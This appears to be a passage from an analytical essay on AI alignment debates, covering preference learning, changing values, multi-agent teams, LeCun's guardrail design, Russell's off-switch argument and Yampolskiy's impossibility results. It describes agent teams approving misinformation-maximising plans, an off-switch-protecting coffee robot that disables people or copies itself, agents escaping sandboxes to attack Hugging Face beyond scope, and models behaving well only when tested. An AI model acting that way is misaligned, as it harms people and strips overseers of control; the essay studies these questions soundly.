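The way the sample was chosen makes the figure for preferences less surprising. Smart and colleagues started from four heavily cited papers, all closely associated with learning from human preferences. They collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cited these, sorted them by number of citations, and discarded those that mentioned value alignment only in passing. Researchers who cite work on learning from preferences can be expected to use preferences. The sample also includes no work published since 2024.

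The annotators' agreement was also uneven. Smart and colleagues report about 85% agreement overall, but the 15 rates they list average about 70%. Annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether a paper relied on preferences or principles, 80% on whether it stated whose values counted, and 75% on whether it defined value. They agreed only 51% of the time on whether a paper treated values as fixed or changing, so the finding that 53% of papers treated them as fixed is not very reliable.

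The broad result is still believable. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 172 papers gathered in a different way and found that definitions of value alignment were often shallow and sometimes missing. Some developers have acknowledged this gap. Smart and colleagues quote the OpenAI paper that introduced RLHF for following instructions, in which the developers say they aligned GPT-3 with the preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and researchers, and not with any broader notion of human values.

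Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, explain why the substitution matters. A preference ranks one option above another without giving the reason. If Ben prefers the partial answer about medicine, he may care about safety, or he may just like short replies. He would click the same answer in either case, but the two motives call for opposite responses when he asks for a long list of side effects. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct preferences from values such as honesty or health, so a system that learns only the preferences will struggle in cases that nobody has rated.

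Sometimes there is no preference to learn. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone who must choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. This person may be unable to say that either is better. The options aren't equal either, because then adding a hundred dollars to one would make it better, and it plainly wouldn't. A single score per option cannot express this. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest methods that can, such as keeping a separate score for each value. They would align AI systems with standards that suit each system's social role and are negotiated by the people concerned. They therefore keep the idea of alignment but reject preferences as its target.

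### Values that change

Attitudes to sexuality, gender and acceptable speech have changed greatly within living memory, and a system aligned with the values of 1960 would offend most people now. Developers can manage such changes by retraining the system, but a system can also meet its target by changing people's values to fit its behaviour. Großmann calls this "performative target shift", and suggests that people who use AI every day may gradually become more willing to let it act for them.

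Suppose a news app learns to please a reader who likes balanced reporting. Over a year it shows her increasingly angry articles, until she prefers them and rates the app highly. The app is now well aligned with her present preferences but not with those she had a year ago. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) models such situations mathematically and finds that existing alignment techniques may reward a system for influencing people in questionable ways. It also compares eight natural definitions of alignment that treat changing preferences differently, and finds that all of them may either permit undesirable influence or make the system too cautious to be practical.

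Forbidding all influence on what people care about would be absurd, because a good teacher changes what pupils care about. Distinguishing the teacher from the news app requires a standard for acceptable influence, and the reader's preferences can't provide one when the app has changed those preferences. This is probably the hardest of the three doubts for a developer who relies on ratings, and collecting more ratings won't help.

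### Aligned systems and misaligned groups

In the vote on medicine, each of the three people had a consistent ranking, but the group did not. Großmann similarly claims that a group of AI systems may not be aligned even if each system in it is. Thousands of assistants might each help a resident write a reasonable objection to a building project, and together overwhelm a planning office set up to handle fifty letters.

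Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this claim in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*. They gave 12 tasks to single AI agents and to teams of agents running on the same model. In ten tasks, the agents acted as business consultants in situations drawn from cases where US federal agencies had penalised companies. For example, one client was a regional bank that wanted higher profits, a goal that a real lender had pursued through discriminatory loans. The other two tasks were to build software that recommends news and software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis.

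With Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, the teams did better than single agents on business goals but worse on ethics. For the consultants, ethics meant adherence to the published principles that Anthropic uses to train Claude. Single agents sometimes earned a perfect ethics score by refusing the job, but excluding refusals only narrowed the gap from 2.92 to 2.27 points on the seven-point scale. Human raters who did not know which proposals came from teams also judged the teams' work less ethical.

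The transcripts suggest how this happened. Managers split up the work, and agents with narrow tasks, such as financial projections, did not consider the ethics of the whole task. When an agent raised concerns, others ignored its emails and then stopped writing to it. In one run of the news task, an agent designed a balanced way of ranking articles but then approved a colleague's plan that maximised misinformation.

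A newer model, Opus 4.5, nearly closed the gap in the consulting and sepsis tasks, but not in the news task, and Shen and colleagues found no consistent gap with OpenAI's models. Großmann also concedes that no study of this kind has shown that the individual agents started out perfectly aligned. The experiment shows that testing agents individually is not enough, but not that groups of aligned agents generally go wrong.

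Groups can also be more reliable than their members. *Artificial Organisations* (2026) points out that human institutions separate duties and audit results, so they do not depend on everyone having good character. It applies the same idea to AI by using software to restrict what each agent can see, so that the agents that check work have different information from the agents that produce it. Großmann would reply that someone must align the group, and then the society it operates in. That seems right, but the same is true of hospitals and banks, and training doctors and bankers is still worthwhile.

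### Does alignment need a complete account of values?

Intent alignment requires much less than a ranking of outcomes that holds for everyone, which much of this criticism assumes an aligned system needs. Christiano's *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* separates the problem of getting an AI to try to do the right thing from the problem of working out which thing is right. His model for an aligned AI is a human assistant, who can book a flight without deciding whether liberty matters more than equality, and can ask when instructions are unclear.

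This answer works well when one person makes a request that mainly affects that person, but less well when several people have a claim on the system. If Ana asks for a full table of doses and the company that runs the chatbot prefers referrals, somebody has to decide whose intent counts. LaCroix says the usual definition leaves that question open.

In a 2024 essay for the AI Objectives Institute, which Eckersley founded, Grietzer goes further and doubts that a system must learn human values at all. Learning someone's values isn't enough, since a system could understand them perfectly and not care. People also manage to be caring and helpful to their friends without fully knowing what those friends care about or plan to do with their lives. But friends share a great deal of background, notice when they have given offence, and rarely have much power over each other. A system that deals with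 millions of strangers has fewer of these safeguards, so it needs more explicit rules about what it may do to them.

### Choosing a fair procedure

Those rules don't require moral agreement. In *A Matter of Principle?* (2025), Gabriel and the philosopher Geoff Keeling argue that "human intentions" and "helpful, honest and harmless" are incomplete as targets and rest on the wrong kind of justification. They propose aligning AI with principles produced by a fair process. Ana, Ben and Chloe could then accept a policy that two of them dislike, because the company chose it fairly, just as citizens accept laws they voted against.

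Großmann finds this more plausible than assuming one correct set of values, but argues that it replaces the problem of finding the right values with the problem of defining a fair process. Gabriel's earlier paper illustrates the difficulty by considering three ways to find fair principles. One could look for principles that people around the world already share, such as human rights, ask what people would choose if they did not know their place in society, or combine people's actual views through something like a vote. These methods may well give different answers, and voting is again subject to Arrow's theorem.

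Großmann's answer is correct, but it is less damaging than it sounds. People who disagree about abortion or taxes often agree that elections should be free and judges should not take bribes, so moving the dispute from values to procedures can shrink it. The answer does rule out the idea that a company meets the demand for fairness simply by using a procedure. In *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* (2025), Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov examine crowdsourcing, RLHF and constitutional AI, which trains a model on written principles. They argue that where people reasonably disagree about morality, none of these methods gives a model's controversial answers enough justification or political legitimacy.

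Principles also need interpreting once people have chosen them. The company could adopt "avoid harm" and "respect users' choices" by unanimous vote and still have to decide what to tell Ana about the dose. Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, cites evidence that in a substantial share of the comparisons used for training, the stated principles conflict or favour neither answer. Raters or models then have to use their own judgement, and many of these judgements become visible only in how the system behaves after release. A fair process for AI would therefore need something like courts to interpret the principles, as well as a legislature to choose them.

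## LeCun's view that safety is a design task and Yampolskiy's that it is impossible

Even if people agreed on a fair way to choose a target, engineers would still have to build a system that keeps to it. LeCun expects them to do this in much the same way they made air travel safe, through good design and steady improvement. Yampolskiy thinks nobody can make a superintelligent machine safe.

### Why LeCun is not worried

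LeCun is optimistic partly because he thinks a machine would want power only if someone built that desire into it. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces a 2019 Facebook thread about an article he had written with the neuroscientist Tony Zador. They argued that intelligence "does not generate the drive for domination, any more than horns do". LeCun pointed to orangutans, which are clever but don't try to dominate one another.

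LeCun is equally calm about AI agents that have broken out of their test environments. Of the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, he said, "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do." He blamed the sandboxes meant to contain them, which he called "leaky and horribly designed" (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*).

A leaky sandbox is a design fault, and the company is responsible for it. But the agents were not doing exactly what they had been asked, since one had written that the attack was outside the intended scope. A better sandbox would have stopped the attack, but the agents might still have tried the same thing if they found another gap.

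According to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), LeCun told his audience that almost no current AI agent can predict the outcome of its actions, and that this might be dangerous. In a talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he said that AI systems should be safe by design, whereas developers make language models safe by fine-tuning, or further training. He therefore objects to the usual methods of alignment more than to its aim.

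### Guardrails as costs

The slides for the Brown lecture, LeCun (2026), in *World Models*, describe the design that his company, AMI Labs, wants to build. A world model, *f*, predicts the state of the world that will follow from an action. Starting from the present state, s₀, it predicts that action a₁ will lead to s₁ = f(s₀, a₁), that a₂ will then lead to s₂ = f(s₁, a₂), and so on. A planner searches for the sequence of *n* actions with the lowest total cost:

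total cost = C(sₙ) + G(s₁) + G(s₂) + … + G(sₙ)

*C* is the task cost, which measures how far the final state falls short of what the user asked for. *G* is the guardrail cost, which penalises unsafe states along the way.

Suppose a household robot has to fetch coffee, and its task cost is the number of seconds the trip takes. The hall route takes 30 seconds, but a toddler is playing there and the world model predicts a collision. The dining room route takes 50 seconds. If the guardrail adds 1,000 for a predicted collision, the total cost is 1,030 for the hall and 50 for the dining room, so the robot goes through the dining room.

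This has advantages over RLHF. An engineer can read the collision term, raise it or add another, whereas a language model's caution is spread across billions of numbers that nobody set by hand. But suppose the robot could save five seconds by leaving a full kettle at the edge of a table. That plan has a cost of 45 and involves no collision, so the planner selects it, and the toddler may pull the kettle down later. The designers can add a term for hot liquids within a child's reach, but they would have to do the same for every other hazard.

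Whoever writes *G* has to decide which outcomes are bad and how bad each is compared with a delay. This is the problem of specifying an alignment target, and it brings back the disagreements over values. Making the penalties infinite doesn't help, because almost every action carries some small chance of harm, so the robot would never move. The planner also relies on the world model to predict harms. If the model misses one, the planner won't penalize plans that cause it, and a thorough search will tend to find them.

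LeCun accepts much of this. In Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* (2025), the transcript of a public interview, he claims such a system would be "safe by construction" because it could do nothing except pursue its objective within its guardrails. He then says designing the objectives and guardrails is "not a solved problem", though not an infeasible one. So the construction guarantees that the planner takes the guardrails into account, but people still have to get the guardrails right.

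In the same interview he said an AI system was about as likely to do something dangerous to people as one's next jetliner was to blow up. The interviewer, Nicholas Thompson of The Atlantic, objected that governments regulate aviation far more strictly than AI. LeCun replied that AI for medical diagnosis or driver assistance also needs testing and official approval, and that chatbots don't need it because they can do little harm. He made the comparison again in Seoul in October 2026, saying that developing AI under proper safety standards is safer than building jets (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). But that claim depends on someone setting proper standards and enforcing them, as aviation regulators do.

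### The robot that protects its off switch

The best-known reply to LeCun is that a machine can seek power without a built-in drive to do so, because staying switched on, gaining resources and keeping options open are useful for almost any goal. Researchers call this instrumental convergence. In the 2019 thread, Stuart Russell illustrated it with a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person might switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the person.

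Suppose the coffee is worth 1 and the person will switch the robot off with probability *p*. Leaving the person alone is worth 1 − *p* on average, and pressing the button is worth 1. For any *p* above zero, the best plan is to press the button, even if the robot has no hatred or survival instinct.

LeCun answered that Russell's example was like a car without brakes, which would kill people but which no one would have reason to build. In the example, the brakes correspond to a penalty, *g*, for disabling a person. With this penalty, pressing the button is worth 1 − *g*, so the robot leaves the person alone as long as *g* is greater than *p*.

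Earlier in the thread Zador, arguing on LeCun's side, suggested that an all-powerful robot wouldn't need to kill anyone, because it could put an impenetrable forcefield around its off switch. Russell replied that this is another thing people want to avoid. The forcefield harms nobody, so the robot avoids the penalty and still earns the full reward of 1. The designers must also penalise the robot for using a forcefield, copying itself to another computer or talking the person out of switching it off. Brakes are easier to specify because a car doesn't look for ways round them.

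LeCun also replied that the robot has no further reason to protect itself once the coffee has arrived. That is true of errands, but not of open-ended jobs such as making money on the stock market, another participant's example. He added that engineers could add new terms to the objective whenever bad behaviour appeared. But a planner that foresees the change has the same reason to prevent it as to prevent a shutdown, unless its objective already covers that case. As a last resort, LeCun proposed a second, specialised machine to neutralise the first. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio inferred from Russell's remarks that the second machine could be misaligned as well.

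LeCun and Russell argued about a real system, Facebook's ranking software. LeCun said the company had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and had later stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion. He considered such changes the normal way to deal with side effects. Russell thought the example proved his own point, since Facebook had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people. Both were right. Facebook made the mistake despite having many clever engineers, and it could correct the mistake because the software had no means of resisting.

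Neither side estimated how often a system would behave like the coffee robot. TurnTrout, in *review of debate on instrumental convergence*, complains that they should have debated the probability that seeking power is optimal, or that a system learns to seek it. Russell's calculation shows that seeking power can be optimal for a very ordinary goal, but it doesn't show that training will produce a system that makes the calculation, or that designers will leave such a system the opportunity to seek power.

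### LeCun's forecasts and late 2026

LeCun's design can make AI safer only if companies use it. He expects that they will have to, because he thinks language models will never reach human-level intelligence. At Brown he called the belief that they will "complete BS", and said that at best researchers might be convinced within five years that they were on a good path. If he is wrong, companies could build very capable systems from language models, which he considers unsafe by design.

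In a 2025 interview, LeCun said that language models could not understand the physical world, remember persistently, reason or plan well enough. Gamble's *AI for the Real World* quotes him as saying that the models cannot really search for an answer, and that chain of thought, in which a model writes out intermediate steps, is a very inefficient way of approaching reasoning.

These claims about reasoning and planning look weak beside a result published in September 2026. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude worked largely autonomously for 11 days to produce the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem, a task mathematicians had been working on since 2024. Claude wrote 13 million lines of code and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems. A model that writes an attempt, has a proof checker reject it and tries again is searching for an answer, even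 if the search happens outside the network. LeCun may still be right that this is inefficient.

LeCun has also narrowed one of his claims. French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* reports that at the VivaTech fair in Paris he described language models as a way to spread knowledge, not generate it. In Seoul he said that current AI reproduces existing knowledge except in mathematics and software development. The software exception is important for safety because banks, power grids and AI companies all run on software.

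None of this applies to LeCun's examples from the physical world, such as a robot that can clear a dinner table without training, and his five-year forecast is still unresolved. But an agent can break into a company's computers without being able to clear a table. The forecast matters less for safety than LeCun suggests, because a system may be dangerous well before it matches people at everything.

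### Yampolskiy's four requirements

Yampolskiy starts with a machine more intelligent than people in every respect. In his 2024 book *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable*, he argues that people could be sure such a machine was safe only if they could explain, predict, verify and control what it does, and that each of these has limits. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) surveys such limits and rates how well researchers have proved them.

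| Requirement | The argument against it | The survey's rating of the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Explainable | An explanation that people can follow leaves things out, and a complete one is too complex to follow | Not proved, and it depends on treating an explanation as a proof |
| Predictable | Anyone who could predict every choice of a smarter machine would be as smart as the machine | Not fully rigorous, since the meaning of "superhuman" is unclear |
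| Verifiable | No procedure can check every possible program | Proved |
| Controllable | A machine that obeys every order cannot obey the order to disobey | Not fully rigorous, and only under "degenerate conditions" |

The arguments about prediction and control prove less than their titles suggest. Anyone can predict that the best chess programs will beat a beginner, even without being able to predict each move. For safety, it may be enough to predict which things a system will never do. Ordering a machine to disobey creates a contradiction, but a machine that gets stuck on it has not harmed anyone.

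Brcic and Yampolskiy argue more convincingly that control isn't enough for safety, because people often make unsafe choices. They distinguish four kinds of control. At one end, the machine takes orders literally, and at the other, it decides for itself what is best for a person in the long run. People have less control as the machine does more to protect them from their own bad orders.

The survey also sorts impossibility results into five kinds. Deductive results limit what anyone can prove, and inductive results limit what anyone can learn from finite experience. The third kind covers cases where different inner workings produce the same data. The fourth kind, trade-offs, covers cases where several desirable properties cannot all hold at once, and it includes Arrow's theorem and Eckersley's results. In the fifth, a solution exists but would take too long to compute. Yampolskiy's strongest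 argument is deductive and has a short proof.

### Why no program can check every program

For any computer program P, we can write a second program Q that runs P in isolation, so that nothing P does can affect the outside world. Q's only other action is to delete the user's files if P finishes, so Q misbehaves if and only if P finishes.

A perfect alignment checker would classify Q as misaligned if P finishes and as aligned if P runs forever. It could therefore determine whether any given program finishes, or "halts".

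In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can determine in every case whether a given program will halt. If such a halting checker existed, someone could use it to write a program, D, that reads the code of any program and works out whether that program would halt when given its own code. D would then run forever if the answer was yes and halt if it was no. Given its own code, D would halt if and only if it didn't halt, which is a contradiction. The halting checker therefore cannot exist, and neither can the perfect alignment checker. Alignment in this sense is undecidable, meaning that no single program can judge it correctly in every case.

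The proof rules out a checker that is right about every program, but not one that approves some safe programs, never approves an unsafe one, and answers "don't know" for the rest. A regulator could refuse to license any program that gets a "don't know". The proof also doesn't prevent people from verifying a particular program, and they can choose to build programs that are easy to verify.

A project by Anthropic and the company Theorem shows how far this can go. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 entry points, small test programs that feed data into the libraries. They establish that, in a modelled computing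 environment, these programs exit without crashing on any input under 64 megabytes. Testing could not cover every such input, because an input can have more than 500 million bits.

Turing's result applies to crashing as much as to alignment, since no program can tell for every program whether it will crash. Claude still settled the question for these programs with proofs, which were possible because there was a precise statement of what to prove. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) explains that the team automatically turned existing tests into formal specifications. Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a tool for compressing data, conforms to a published standard. No comparable standard defines a good answer to a frightened patient, and a large neural network has no readable code to start from.

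### Building alignment in

In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) use the halting problem to argue for a position LeCun could accept. They say a system's architecture should guarantee alignment, because nobody can reliably check an arbitrary model for it afterwards. Developers can start with components they have proved aligned and combine them in ways that preserve alignment.

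Melo and colleagues' simplest example is a filter. A "judge" function examines each output of a model that always halts, and the system replaces any output the judge rejects with a harmless substitute. By construction, the system never returns an output that the judge has rejected. Melo and colleagues admit that the main difficulty is defining the judge. The impossibility argument and LeCun's guardrails both leave this problem unsolved.

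A language model that writes one answer will always stop if developers limit the answer's length, but an agent runs the model in a loop and might continue forever. The judge may also approve every step of a plan that is harmful as a whole, such as a long series of small bank transfers that empties an account. Melo and colleagues propose forcing the agent into a final state after a fixed number of steps, which makes checking possible in principle. This limit also resembles LeCun's point that the robot has no more reason to preserve itself once the coffee arrives.

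Gumbau Mezquita (2026) replies in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that this secures only one system at one moment. If the system can rewrite itself, no algorithm can decide in every case whether it will still be safe after the next change. Asking a second AGI to supervise doesn't help, because someone then has to verify the supervisor. He concludes that a safety certificate can last only if the system has stopped changing its behaviour and is therefore no longer general.

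But "in every case" matters here too. Developers could allow a system to make only those changes that come with a proof of safety. Gumbau Mezquita considers this option and counts it as a sacrifice, since the system would have to forgo useful changes that it could not prove safe. The sacrifice is real, and competing companies might not want to make it. Still, choosing how much generality to give up is quite different from being unable to build anything safe.

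### What tests can and cannot show

Without proof, developers rely on tests. The philosopher Marcus Arvan (2024), in *'Interpretability' and 'Alignment' Are Fool's Errands*, argues that tests can never show that a language model is aligned. Any finite set of good results fits both a model that always behaves well and endless others that pass every test but behave badly in some untried situation. For example, a model might give sound medical advice only until a certain date. He thinks looking inside the model doesn't help, because researchers also have to interpret what they find there from finite evidence.

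The obvious reply is that this is the general problem of induction, which David Hume raised in the eighteenth century. The fact that a bridge has held so far is consistent with the theory that it will collapse next week, but people still cross it because they know something about steel and have no reason to take that theory seriously. Brcic and Yampolskiy make a related point about the "no free lunch" theorems, which show that no learning method beats any other when averaged over all possible problems. This result depends on giving every problem equal weight, and a method can do better when the world has more structure than that assumes.

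This is a good answer to Arvan's claim of impossibility, but it works less well for AI than for bridges, because engineers understand steel much better than anyone understands a large language model. Unlike a bridge, some models also reason about whether they are being tested. Developers therefore need evidence to rule out the serious possibility that a model behaves well only during tests.

Even a very reliable model can fail often if enough people use it. At a failure rate of one in ten million, a billion uses would produce about 100 failures. Showing that the rate is that low is also hard. To be 95% confident of it, developers would need about 30 million independent trials with no failures, and the trials would have to resemble real use.

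Whether 100 failures are acceptable depends on what happens in each. An airline could pay for 100 mistaken promises of refunds, but 100 successful attacks on hospitals would be a disaster. Passengers fly even though nobody has proved that airliners cannot crash. Brcic and Yampolskiy conclude that the deductive results rule out a 100% guarantee, and LeCun's comparison with jetliners doesn't require one. In the 2019 thread, Bengio suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, while Russell was unwilling to take the remaining risk with humanity's existence.

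LeCun's approach depends on people noticing failures and correcting the objective, as Facebook did. Brcic and Yampolskiy define a catastrophic outcome as one from which a system cannot return to an acceptable state, so correcting the objective afterward would be too late. The halting proof does not show whether a failure would be of that kind. For a particular system, developers can at least investigate what it has access to, whether it can copy itself or block a shutdown, and whether people could restore what it might damage.
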